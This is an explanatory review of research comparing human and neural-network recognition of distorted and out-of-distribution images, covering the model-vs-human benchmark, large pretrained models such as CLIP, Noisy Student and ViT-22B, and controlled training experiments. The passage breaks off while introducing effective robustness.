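# Has large-scale pretraining closed the gap between human and machine recognition of out-of-distribution images?

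## What is being compared

Object recognition means naming the thing in a picture. People do it in a fraction of a second. Since 2012 the best computer systems for the task have been deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that training software tunes on example images. By 2015 these networks made fewer errors than a trained person on the field's standard photographs. But they did badly when researchers blurred the photographs, added noise to them or replaced them with drawings, and people coped with most of these changes much better. From 2021 on, networks trained on far larger collections of images began to match human accuracy on many of the altered pictures. How strongly this shows that they can recognize objects in unfamiliar kinds of images depends largely on which images they were trained on.

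### Training and testing on ImageNet

The standard photographs come from ImageNet, a dataset of over 14 million images that people labelled with more than 20,000 categories. Most research uses a subset of about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, and "ImageNet" on its own usually means this subset. Many of the classes are very specific, including over a hundred breeds of dog.

In training, the network takes an image's pixel values and outputs a score for each of the 1,000 classes. The software compares the scores with the correct label, calculates whether increasing or decreasing each parameter would raise the correct class's score, and adjusts each parameter slightly in that direction. It repeats this over many passes through the training set. Researchers then measure accuracy on images the network has never processed, taken from the same sources as the training images.

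An annual competition that began in 2010 scored every entry on the same test set by top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues reported an error of 5.1% for a person in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Networks passed that mark in 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported 4.94%. The person had practised on ImageNet pictures and could look at 13 example images for each class. Most of the person's errors came from failing to distinguish similar classes or not realising that a class was on the list. The comparison therefore partly tested how well a person could keep 1,000 labels in mind, and *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* cautioned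 that its result did not show machine vision to be better in general.

This procedure does not require a network to rely on the same features as people. Any regularity that helps to sort the training images will also help on the test images, provided both come from the same source. If a patch of fur is enough to identify a dog, the network does not need to learn a dog's shape. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) calls such regularities shortcuts. An ordinary test set cannot reveal them, because they work there too. They fail when the test images differ from the training images in a way that breaks the regularity.

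### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on. Test images that differ in this way are out-of-distribution (OOD). Whether an image is OOD depends on the training set. A pencil sketch is OOD relative to ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, but not relative to a collection of sketches.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separate synthetic shifts, where someone alters an existing test set by computation, from natural ones, which arise from differences in lighting, place or the way people gathered the pictures. Distortions are synthetic. Uniform noise is a typical example. In the laboratory version that recurs through this literature, the experimenter turns a photograph grey, lowers its contrast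 to 30% and then adds a separate random number to every pixel. If *x* is the pixel's original brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, the new value is

0.3*x* + 0.35 + *u*,

where *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −*w* and *w*. The width *w* works as a dial. At 0 there is no noise, at 0.1 the picture looks grainy, and at 0.9 the sum leaves the permitted range for 44% of pixels, which then become pure black or pure white. The correct label stays the same throughout.

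Renditions are drawings, paintings, sketches and other depictions made by people, with no such setting to adjust. Fang and colleagues count them among the natural shifts. One widely used set, ImageNet-Sketch, consists of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. A sketch of a dog keeps the outline and perhaps an eye and a collar, but it has no colour, usually no lawn in the background, and pen strokes in place of fur. Another set, ImageNet-R, contains art, patterns and similar renditions of 200 of the classes.

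### The gap in 2017 and 2018

The reference point for later work is an experiment by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They tested people and three ImageNet-trained networks on twelve kinds of image distortion, at up to eight strengths each, and recorded 82,880 human trials in a darkened laboratory. Because people can't be expected to know all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they grouped some of them into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. Observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise that cuts short further processing in the brain, and had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The short exposure was meant to make the comparison fair to the networks, which process an image in a single forward pass, whereas the brain also sends signals back from later stages to earlier ones. Each network's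 answer was the category whose ImageNet classes had the highest total score.

People and networks did about equally well when the change affected only colour. On everything else people were ahead, by a little for low contrast and by a lot for noise, blur and rotation. A smaller forerunner with slightly older networks, by Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, shows how large the difference was. These are its accuracies for uniform noise, where guessing would give 6.25%:

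| | No noise (*w* = 0) | Mild noise (*w* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| People (five observers) | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

VGG-16 started nine points above the human average and ended 31 points below it. The same experimenters also used "eidolon" distortions, which shift parts of the picture so that it looks like something seen from the corner of the eye. At the strength where the difference was greatest, people named 75.3% of the images correctly and the networks averaged 38.3%. Five observers is a small group, but each completed over a thousand trials per session, and the choice of observers could not produce differences nearly this large.

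The networks also failed in an odd way, putting more and more images in a single category as the noise grew. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of all images. People who could no longer recognize the object spread their guesses over all 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a network may process noise as part of the object's texture, while people perceive it as a layer in front of the object. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the shortcut account well.

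Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam of Arizona State University reached the same conclusion using quite different methods. For *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), they recruited 15 people online to tell apart ten dog breeds under blur and noise, with no time limit and with example pictures available. The participants scored 92.9% on clean images, about the same as the networks, and did much better than the networks on distorted ones. For a follow-up, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), they tested eight people in a laboratory, showing each picture for only 100 milliseconds and using easy classes such as elephant and flamingo. People again did far better under distortion. Since the gap appears with both long and very short viewing, extra viewing time cannot fully explain it.

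Training on distorted images is an obvious remedy, but the two groups got different results from it. Dodge and Karam fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on noisy or blurred images. This helped, but the networks stayed well below people on dog breeds, and on the easy classes they caught up except at the strongest distortions. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on distorted images, and each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on. The amount of data probably explains much of the disagreement, because Dodge and Karam had 25 training images per class, while Geirhos and colleagues used about a fifth of ImageNet.

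Their more important finding concerns distortions a network had not trained on. They trained one network on eight kinds of image at once but left out uniform noise, and trained another in the same way but left out salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Both networks did well on the kinds of image they had trained on, but each scored between 11% and 14% on the missing noise, not far above guessing. A network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. So by 2018 it was clear that an ordinary network could learn to handle almost any distortion it trained on, but that this training hardly helped with a new one. Geirhos and colleagues left open whether the cause was the architecture, the training data or the training method.

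### Newer architectures and larger training sets

All the networks in those experiments were convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides small filters, often only three pixels wide, across the image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and later layers combine these responses over wider and wider areas. The main alternative, the vision transformer (ViT), cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. It then applies attention, which updates every patch with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. Opposite corners of the image can therefore affect each other from the first layer, whereas in a CNN this takes many layers.

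The other change was the amount of data. Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so training on many more images than ImageNet contains requires another source of labels. The main methods differ mostly in which source they use.

The simplest way to enlarge the training set is to use the hand-labelled ImageNet images that the 1,000-class subset leaves out. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a Google project, trained CNNs on three sets of increasing size. The middle version, BiT-M, used the full ImageNet, which has 14.2 million images in about 21,000 classes. The largest used JFT, an internal Google collection of about 300 million automatically labelled images, with about one label in five wrong. Google later enlarged its internal collection to about 4 billion images. In all these cases, researchers pretrain the network on the large set, then adapt it to a specific task with a shorter round of fine-tuning.

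Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used machine-made labels instead of JFT's own. They trained a "teacher" network on ImageNet, used it to label the 300 million JFT images, and trained a "student" network of at least the same size on both sets of images. The student then became the teacher for the next round, three times over. The "noise" in the method's name refers to randomly altering the images and randomly switching off parts of the student during its training. If Noisy Student recognises distorted pictures well, the alterations may be part of the reason, along with the extra images.

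Social media users label images for free when they add hashtags. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018) had already trained CNNs from scratch to predict the hashtags on billions of Instagram images. At Facebook, Yalniz, Jégou and colleagues combined this with the teacher-student scheme in *Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for image classification* (2019). Their "semi-weakly supervised" (SWSL) models start from 940 million public images with at least one of 1,500 hashtags that match ImageNet classes. Only the teacher's training uses the hashtags. The teacher then picks the images it scores highest for each class, the student trains on those, and a final round of training on ImageNet itself corrects some of the labelling errors.

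Each student trained on only a fraction of the images in its set. PyTorch's *Semi-supervised and semi-weakly supervised ImageNet Models* reports that the SWSL student used 64 million of the 940 million images. Noisy Student used 81 million distinct images out of 300 million, after Xie and colleagues dropped low-confidence images and balanced the classes. The remaining images affected the students at most indirectly, through the teacher or the selection. Both students still had about fifty times as many distinct images as ImageNet contains, but a chart that plots them at 300 and 940 million overstates the difference between them and reverses their order in terms of the images the students themselves trained on.

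CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from 400 million web images and their accompanying text instead of a fixed list of classes. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for text. Training takes a batch of pairs, computes the similarity of every image to every text, and adjusts both networks so that the true pairs score high and the mismatched ones low. To classify an image, a user writes a short text for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the text most similar to the image. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model needs only the names of the categories, so it can take an ImageNet-style test without having trained on ImageNet's labels.

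### Accuracy, errors and familiarity

Suppose a person and a network each name 80 out of 100 blurred images correctly. They may have missed the same 20 images, or two sets of 20 with no image in common. Their accuracy is equal in both cases, but only the first gives reason to suspect that they find the same things difficult. The gap between human and machine recognition can therefore mean a difference in accuracy or a difference in which images are misjudged, and a network can close the first gap without closing the second.

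Early experiments hinted that people and networks make different mistakes. Dodge and Karam found little correlation between the dog breeds that people confused and those that networks confused. In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues gave people stronger noise than the networks to equalize their accuracy, but their patterns of confusion still became less alike as the task got harder. These analyses compared errors by category rather than by image. The 2018 data could not settle whether people and networks fail on the same images, because each observer had seen different ones. The 2021 benchmark showed the same images to several people, which makes it possible to compute error consistency, a measure of agreement on individual images.

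A network can score higher than people on a task and still solve it in a different way. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones. The network scored 99.95%, and people scored about 88%. When they changed the thickness or colour of the lines, which they expected would not affect people, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance.

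The other complication is that the test images may resemble pictures the models saw in training. The 17 test sets of the 2021 benchmark were designed for networks trained on ImageNet, and for those networks, sketches and stylised pictures are new. But the web is full of drawings, posters, grainy phone pictures and black-and-white photographs, and a model trained on several hundred million web images may have seen many of them. The 2018 experiments showed that even an ordinary CNN does very well on a distortion it was trained on. If a web-trained model does well on sketches, we can't tell from its accuracy whether it has learned to generalise as people seem to or has simply seen many sketches. Google's teams removed copies of certain test images from JFT before training, but this left all the other pictures in the same style in the training data.

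Dodge and Karam objected that comparing people with networks trained only on clean images favours the people, who may have seen plenty of blur and noise. Geirhos and colleagues in effect replied with the eidolon images, which hardly anyone can have seen before but which people still recognised well. That reply is fairly convincing for eidolons but weaker for blur, and it does not apply to drawings, since every adult has seen thousands of them.

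*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, says the approach relies on the hope that a large and varied enough training set will make everything "effectively in-distribution", and calls that hope naive. Its counterexample is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that very simple programs classify well after a little training. CLIP classified only 88% of them correctly. OpenAI's researchers searched CLIP's 400 million training images and found almost none that looked like MNIST's digits.

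## Laboratory comparisons on 17 kinds of altered image

The 2018 experiments compared people only with CNNs trained on ImageNet. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with 52 models, twelve of them trained on at least ten times as many images as ImageNet contains. The 90 human observers completed 85,120 trials. The resulting benchmark, model-vs-human, is the most direct evidence that large-scale pretraining has brought machine accuracy up to the human level. The best models score higher than people on average, but in 2021 people were still ahead on five of the 17 sets of images. The human score also comes from observers who saw each image for a fifth of a second.

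### The pictures and the observers

Twelve of the sets reuse distortions from 2018. Geirhos and colleagues tested four new people on each of these sets, this time showing all four the same pictures. The researchers cropped the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels, the networks' input size. The other five sets come from existing collections, and three of them (edges, silhouettes and cue conflict) already had suitable human answers.

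| Set | What happens to the picture | Observers | Higher accuracy in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | It loses its colour | 4 | Best models |
| False colour | Each colour changes to its opposite | 4 | Best models |
| Low contrast | Light and dark areas move towards mid-grey | 4 | Best models |
| Uniform noise | Each pixel's brightness changes at random | 4 | Best models |
| High-pass filter | Only fine detail remains | 4 | Best models |
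| Low-pass filter | Only coarse detail remains (blur) | 4 | People |
| Phase noise | The wave patterns that add up to the picture shift at random | 4 | Best models |
| Power equalisation | All pictures get the same balance of coarse and fine detail | 4 | Best models |
| Rotation | It turns by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 4 | Best models |
| Eidolon I, II and III | Parts of it shift, as if seen from the corner of the eye | 4 each | Best models |
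| Stylised | A painting's texture replaces the original texture | 5 | Best models |
| Sketch | A drawing takes the place of a photograph | 7 | People |
| Edge | Only the contours remain | 10 | People |
| Silhouette | Only the filled-in outline remains | 10 | People |
| Cue conflict | The texture of a different object covers the shape | 10 | People |

The procedure was the same as in 2018. Observers saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise, and clicked on one of 16 categories. They sat 107 cm from a calibrated screen, and the picture was less than 6 cm wide. Everyone first did 320 practice trials on undistorted pictures, with a beep after each mistake. They got no feedback in the experiment itself, so they could not learn a distortion by trial and error. Observers were paid €10 an hour or given course credit, with a bonus of up to €15 for accuracy.

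Each distortion was tested on only four people. Vision scientists call this a small-N design, in which a few observers each do over a thousand trials under tight control. Geirhos and colleagues preferred it to recruiting hundreds of people online because a laboratory let them control timing to the millisecond, viewing distance and screen brightness, which matters a lot for low-contrast pictures. They could also test everyone's eyesight and make sure nobody was doing something else at the same time. The method works well for detecting large differences like those found in 2018, but much less well for deciding whether a model is one or two points above people in general, since four observers may easily differ from the population by that much.

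### From 1,000 classes to 16 categories

The 16 categories are the everyday ones from 2018, which psychologists call basic or entry-level categories. They cover 227 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the benchmark doesn't test recognition of the other 773.

A network trained on ImageNet outputs 1,000 probabilities, which researchers must convert into one of 16 answers. Geirhos and colleagues decided against training a new 16-output final layer for every network because this involves further choices, such as which images to use and how long to train, that could favour some networks over others. In one small network, ShuffleNet, the final layer holds more than half of all the parameters, so retraining it would change most of the network.

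Instead they average. The score of a category is the mean of the probabilities that the network gives to the ImageNet classes in it, and the category with the highest mean is the network's answer. The reason for taking the mean and not the total follows from Bayes' rule. In ImageNet the 1,000 classes are about equally common. In the experiment the 16 *categories* are equally common, so if category *k* contains *n* classes, each of them has a prior probability of 1/(16*n*) instead of 1/1,000. Bayes' rule says to multiply each of the network's probabilities *p* by the ratio of the new prior to the old one, and then to add up the results within the category:

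score of *k* = (1,000/16) × (1/*n*) × (sum of *p* over the *n* classes in *k*).

The factor 1,000/16 is the same for all categories, so the choice between them depends only on the mean probability of each category's classes. If a noisy picture leads a network to spread 40% of its probability evenly over a hundred dog breeds and put 10% on a category with only one class, summing the probabilities would select "dog" because ImageNet has so many dog classes. Averaging gives 0.4% for "dog" and 10% for the other category, which is therefore chosen.

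CLIP has no fixed classes and works from the names of the categories, so someone has to choose how to phrase them. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports that a large CLIP model's accuracy on the benchmark was 55% with one phrasing per category and 71% with 80 phrasings combined. This 16-point difference is as large as the gap between an ordinary CNN and people, but it has nothing to do with how well the model copes with distortion in particular.

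### Which pictures count

The benchmark's main score, OOD accuracy, is the share of correct answers, averaged first over the strengths of each distortion and then over the 17 sets with equal weight. (OOD here means out of distribution relative to ImageNet.) Geirhos and colleagues leave out the easiest version in each of the twelve distortion sets, such as the full-contrast or unrotated picture, because it does not test generalisation. They also leave out every strength at which people average below 20%, because observers who can't make out the object are only guessing and there is little point in comparing a model with guesses. Together, these rules remove the widths 0, 0.6 and 0.9 for uniform noise and the levels 100%, 3% and 1% for contrast. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that 46 combinations of distortion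 and strength remain.

These rules favour people, if anyone. They exclude distortion strengths at which people fail, even if a model succeeds, but include those at which a model fails and people succeed. They also exclude undistorted pictures, on which models usually win. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found this in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* when they reanalysed the benchmark's data with newer models.

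Weighting all 17 image sets equally has a larger effect. Greyscale pictures count for as much as all the strengths of uniform noise together, and the three eidolon sets make up more than a sixth of the score. Ordinary networks already did about as well as people in 2018 when only the colour changed, so there was hardly any gap to close on the greyscale and false-colour sets, and "models lead on 12 of 17" overstates how many gaps have closed since then. Xu and colleagues also object to averaging over strengths, because a step in blur and a step in contrast are not equally hard. They rank each condition by how far it lowers human accuracy, relative to how much accuracy varies among people on undistorted pictures.

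### Accuracy in 2021

Geirhos and colleagues show the human average only as a point in a chart. Wolff and colleagues give it as 72%. The models compare as follows:

| | Images in the pretraining set | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% |
| **People** | | **72%** |
| CLIP (a fairly small version) | 400 million | 70.8% |
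| SWSL, better of two | 940 million | 69.8% |
| BiT-M, best of six | 14 million | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50, a standard CNN | 1.3 million (ImageNet only) | 55.9% |
| AlexNet, a CNN from 2012 | 1.3 million (ImageNet only) | 43.4% |

Only two of the 52 models beat the human average. ViT-L does so by a single point, which is too little to mean anything with so few observers, but Noisy Student leads by 11 points, and Geirhos and colleagues ask whether this marks the start of a new gap in favour of machines. The other ten models with large-scale pretraining score between 65% and 71%, just below people, while the 24 standard CNNs score between 40% and 62%. So in 2021 the typical model with a large pretraining set had nearly caught up with people, and one model had clearly overtaken them.

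This is consistent with models leading on 12 sets, because that claim concerns the *best* models on each set. A model can lead on several sets and still fall behind on average because it does badly on the rest.

A second score measures such unevenness. For every condition, the benchmark's code takes the difference between the model's accuracy and each observer's, squares it, and averages the squares. The score therefore penalizes a model equally for being more accurate than an observer or less accurate by the same amount. CLIP gets 0.023 and ResNet-50 gets 0.087. Taking square roots, CLIP is about 15 percentage points away from an individual observer in a typical condition, and ResNet-50 about 30. Part of this is variation between people. Still, CLIP's average accuracy is only about one point below the human average, so most of its differences must cancel out, with CLIP well above people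 under some distortions and well below them under others. Noisy Student gets 0.040, or about 20 points, mainly because it often beats people. Equal average accuracy is thus weak evidence that a model and a person can handle the same distortions.

### ViT-22B and later models

Google's ViT-22B is a test of how far more data and a larger network can narrow the gap. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, trained it on about 4 billion images from the company's internal JFT collection, with semi-automatic labels from a hierarchy of 30,000 classes. The network cuts each 224-pixel image into 256 patches. Training took 177,000 steps of about 65,000 images each, or roughly three passes through the collection. They then fine-tuned three versions on ImageNet, one each for images 224, 384 and 560 pixels a side.

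On the leaderboard of *modelvshuman*, the benchmark's public toolbox, the 224-pixel version has an OOD accuracy of 83.7%, the highest of any model listed and 12 points above people. It is less than one point ahead of Noisy Student, which is about three years older and was trained on a collection less than a tenth the size. The 384-pixel version scores 79.8%. The 560-pixel version is not among the leaderboard's ten most accurate models, so it scored below 68.2%, worse than both people and the best BiT-M.

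All three versions share the same pretraining, so pretraining on 4 billion images does not guarantee a human-level score. The 560-pixel version does slightly better than the 384-pixel version on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where Djolonga and colleagues measured 90.6% and 90.4%, and on ImageNet-R's art and other renditions. Its drop on the altered images is probably due to their size. The test pictures are 224 pixels wide and have to be enlarged for the 560-pixel version, which makes each grain of noise two and a half times as wide and leaves edges softer than in the pictures used for fine-tuning. If so, the benchmark partly measures how well a model's input size fits the test.

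Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026, though mostly to study which errors models make. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), for example, used it in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* to test their own networks, which mix two training objectives. The most useful new accuracy figure comes from Wolff and colleagues, who tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Its ViT-H-14 model, trained on about 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION, a family of public web datasets, scored 78%. That is six points above the human average, which Noisy Student and ViT-22B also beat, but both of those models depend on JFT, a dataset outsiders can't inspect. Wolff and colleagues tested only image classifiers and CLIP-type models, not the general-purpose chat systems that most people now use.

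### The five sets on which people led

In 2021 people were more accurate than the models on sketches, edges, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred images.

Seven observers each judged 800 sketches from ImageNet-Sketch. Edge pictures keep the lines where brightness changes sharply, and silhouettes keep only the object's outer shape. The edge and silhouette sets have only 160 pictures each, few enough that a model's score can move by about seven points either way by chance alone, so small leads on these two sets may be due to chance.

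In each of the 1,280 cue-conflict images, a program has redrawn one picture in the texture of another, such as an airplane with the skin of an elephant. The benchmark counts the shape as the right answer. People nearly always go by shape, so they are bound to do well here. A network that answers "elephant" gets no credit, even though it has recognised something that is in the picture, so accuracy on this set partly measures agreement with a human preference.

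Low-pass filtering removes fine detail such as fur, feathers and wood grain, and leaves a blurred patch with roughly the object's shape and shading.

In all five sets, texture is missing, very different or misleading, so the viewer has to rely on the overall form. This fits the shortcut account, in which networks recognise a dog by its fur. The stylised images also lose their original texture, yet the best models beat people on them, perhaps because a painting's brushstrokes do not suggest any of the other 15 categories, whereas elephant skin does. Good models seem to cope better with lost texture than with texture that points to a wrong answer.

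The evidence on whether later models have passed people on these five sets is incomplete, because the later papers mostly report averages over all 17. A model could match ViT-22B's average of 83.7% by scoring 100% on the other twelve sets and only 45% on these five.

The results are clearest for blur, where one model has matched people but models in general have not. Jaini and colleagues found that Imagen, a text-to-image generator they adapted as a classifier, was on a par with people on blurred pictures. Its overall accuracy was 71%. But Imagen is unusual because it shrinks every picture to 64 pixels a side before processing it, so it never uses much of the detail that blur removes. In their 2026 comparison, which includes vision-language models, Xu and colleagues report that people still often beat models when the blur is strong.

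For sketches there is only indirect evidence. ViT-22B correctly names about 95% of the images in ImageNet-R, which contains art and drawings of 200 kinds of object. There is no human score for comparison, but a model this accurate with 200 classes has probably caught up with people who have 200 milliseconds to sort sketches into 16. For cue-conflict images, the later figures measure shape bias, the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. ViT-22B reaches 87%, Imagen 99% and people 96%. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports 90% or more for much smaller networks. Shape bias excludes answers that match neither shape nor texture, so a model could score 99% and still name fewer shapes correctly than people do. Whether models have caught up with people on edge images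 and silhouettes remains an open question.

The image sets on which machines beat people also vary with the model and the year. The best models of 2021 beat people on rotated pictures, but Jaini and colleagues found that Imagen and two other generators were considerably worse than people at recognizing them.

### What "human level" means here

People averaged 72% after a single glance at each image. Geirhos and colleagues kept the short exposure and the mask for the same reason as in 2018, to be fair to networks that process an image in a single forward pass. They therefore call the result "human feedforward performance". They acknowledge that people might do better with more time, but argue that this would go beyond what vision scientists call core object recognition, the ability to identify an object within 200 milliseconds without moving the eyes.

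That is a reasonable definition of what the experiment measures, but the time limit now weakens the argument. In 2018 it strengthened the conclusion, because people won despite it. Once models win, the limit may be why. The benchmark can show that a model recognises altered pictures better than a person does at a glance, but not better than a person who looks properly, as people do in most practical uses, such as checking a scan or a blurry photograph.

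The eye picks up less fine detail when a picture appears only briefly. Wolff and colleagues found that a slight blur, with a width of 2.5 pixels, imitates human sensitivity at 200 milliseconds fairly well. When they blurred the test pictures by this amount before passing them to OpenCLIP, its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, exactly the human average. They had picked the width that made the model's errors most like people's, which favours a width that also gives similar accuracy, so the exact match is weaker evidence than it seems. But measurements of human contrast sensitivity published in 1979, long before the benchmark, imply the same width. It is therefore plausible that much of OpenCLIP's lead comes from detail that people have no time to take in.

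Wolff and colleagues give several reasons for not letting people look for longer. People would make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of those that remained would be random slips of attention or of the hand. They would also move their eyes around the picture, which turns a test of perception into something closer to reasoning. These are good reasons when comparing *which* errors people and models make, since that requires plenty of meaningful errors. They don't justify limiting viewing time when comparing accuracy, because anyone asking whether models have caught up needs to know if people make far fewer mistakes after a second look. Participants in the tests for *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark with newer distortions, had longer to look.

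The 16 categories also make the task easy. A network that mistakes a beagle for a basset hound still scores a point for "dog", and so does a person who noticed only four legs and a tail. The benchmark alone doesn't show whether networks or people benefit more. Dodge and Karam's 2017 experiments suggest that networks do, since the ones they tested came much closer to people on easy classes than on dog breeds. Those networks are old, so this is weak evidence. But a model that matches people at telling dogs from trucks in heavy noise may not match experts at telling one breed from another.

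Some of the models' lead probably has little to do with distortion. People make mistakes even on easy pictures when they have to answer quickly. In the 2017 noise experiment, even VGG-16, whose accuracy dropped sharply in mild noise, beat them on the noise-free pictures. OOD accuracy does not correct for this initial advantage. A model that starts ten points above people and loses ten points more than they do under a distortion still ends up with the same OOD accuracy.

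Some models may also have been trained on the undistorted versions of the test pictures, which Wolff and colleagues describe as coming from ImageNet's *training* set. If so, every network trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet had many of these originals in its training data, with the correct labels, while the observers' practice pictures did not overlap with the test. This advantage can't explain much of the progress since 2018, because ResNet-50 has it too and gets 55.9%, and CLIP gets 70.8% without having trained on ImageNet's labels.

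Familiarity with the distortions is harder to rule out. Geirhos and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote about CLIP. They think it unlikely that CLIP's 400 million web images included many eidolon or cue-conflict pictures, but likely that they included many greyscale and low-contrast ones. The best models beat people on the greyscale and low-contrast sets but did worse than people on cue-conflict images. The three eidolon sets do not fit this pattern, because the best models beat people on all of them even though such pictures are rare on the web and elsewhere.

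## Training experiments that separate data, architecture and objective

The models that caught up with people in 2021 had much larger training sets than earlier ones. Most of them also differed in architecture, size or training objective, so a ranking by accuracy can't show which change helped. Some researchers have therefore trained models that differ in as few respects as possible. For sketches, paintings and other natural shifts, these experiments mostly suggest that the gains come from the kinds of image in the training set. Researchers still dispute whether captions add anything when the images are the same. There is less evidence on computed distortions such as noise, but architecture and randomly altering the training images seem to matter there as well.

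### What 52 existing models can show

Geirhos and colleagues used a linear regression to estimate how the OOD accuracy of their 52 models depends on the training set (ImageNet or a larger dataset) and the architecture (CNN or transformer). They also considered the training objective, but their final regression for accuracy does not include it.

Training-set size has a clear effect on accuracy (p = 4.65 × 10⁻⁹), but there is no evidence of a difference between transformers and CNNs (p = 0.86). Training-set size and architecture also interact (p = 0.017), so the effect of each depends on the other. Together, size, architecture and their interaction account for 58% of the variation in accuracy.

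The interaction makes the 0.86 easy to misread. Averaging the accuracies that Geirhos and colleagues list for each kind of model gives:

| | ImageNet only | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|
| CNNs | 54% (37 models) | 70% (9 models) |
| Transformers | 65% (3 models) | 70% (3 models) |

Transformers are 11 points ahead among the models listed as trained on ImageNet alone, and level with CNNs among the rest. In a regression with an interaction, the coefficient for architecture can describe just one of these two columns, and a p-value of 0.86 would fit the right-hand one. It does not show that architecture is irrelevant. (The paper's main text does mention a significant effect of transformers, but that comes from a separate regression on error consistency.)

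Comparisons among these 52 models are weak evidence about causes, because nobody designed the models as an experiment. A factorial design would train every combination of architecture, dataset and objective, ideally several times each. Instead, other groups had built most of these models for their own purposes. Six of the nine CNNs with large training sets are BiT-M models from a single project. CLIP is the only model trained on captions, but it is also a transformer trained on 400 million images. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, combined a large training set with randomly altered images. The large training sets range from 14 million to 940 million images.

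The most closely matched comparison in the data is between two ResNet-50 models, one with ImageNet training, which scores 55.9%, and an SWSL model, which scores 67.7%. The architecture is the same, so the 12-point difference must come from the hashtagged images or the teacher-student method used with them.

### Objectives, labels and architecture

One explanation that Geirhos and colleagues tested more directly is self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels. SimCLR, a popular version, randomly alters each image twice and trains the network to recognise which altered images came from the same original. Most of the eight self-supervised models did no better than ordinary CNNs on distorted images, but the three SimCLR models did unusually well on noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering.

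SimCLR's random alterations (crops, flips, colour changes and blur) are stronger than those in standard training, so Geirhos and colleagues compared it with networks of the same width trained on labelled images with the same alterations. SimCLR's advantage disappeared, which shows that it had come from the alterations, even though they include neither noise nor high-pass filtering.

The widest SimCLR network, four times as wide as ResNet-50, scores 67.7% after training only on ImageNet's images, the same as the SWSL ResNet-50. So a larger training set is not the only way to gain 12 points on this benchmark.

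Adversarial training also changes the objective. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the small change in pixel values that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the changed image. Five versions of ResNet-50 differ in how large this change may be. The network scores 54.5% without adversarial training, 55.1% with the weakest form and 50.1% with the strongest. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy. Yet stronger adversarial training made the networks rely more on shape, so a more human-like preference for shape does not guarantee that a network copes with random distortions.

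About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so CLIP may have done well simply because it learned from better labels. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images, then trained one ResNet-50 on CLIP's top label for each image and another on its full set of probabilities. Neither was much better than a standard ResNet-50 on the altered images, so CLIP's labels for ordinary photographs evidently do not explain its robustness.

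The last comparison keeps CLIP's training method but replaces its vision transformer with a ResNet-50. This version did badly on nearly everything except high-pass images. A huge collection of web images and CLIP's objective are therefore not enough alone, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that architecture and objective interact. It's not clear why a CNN would do so much worse here, since BiT-M and SWSL are also CNNs. Unlike CLIP, those models had a final round of training on ImageNet's labels, which may have helped them with distorted ImageNet photographs.

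### Effective robustness

Raw accuracy on altered images does not correct for how good a classifier a model is on ordinary ones. Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020 that tries to do so, and Fang and colleagues use it throughout their work on CLIP. The effective robustness of a model is

ρ = acc_shifted − β(acc_ImageNet),

where the two accuracies are the model's own, and β is a curve fitted to many ImageNet-trained models. For any ImageNet accuracy, β gives the accuracy on the shifted images that such a model typically has.

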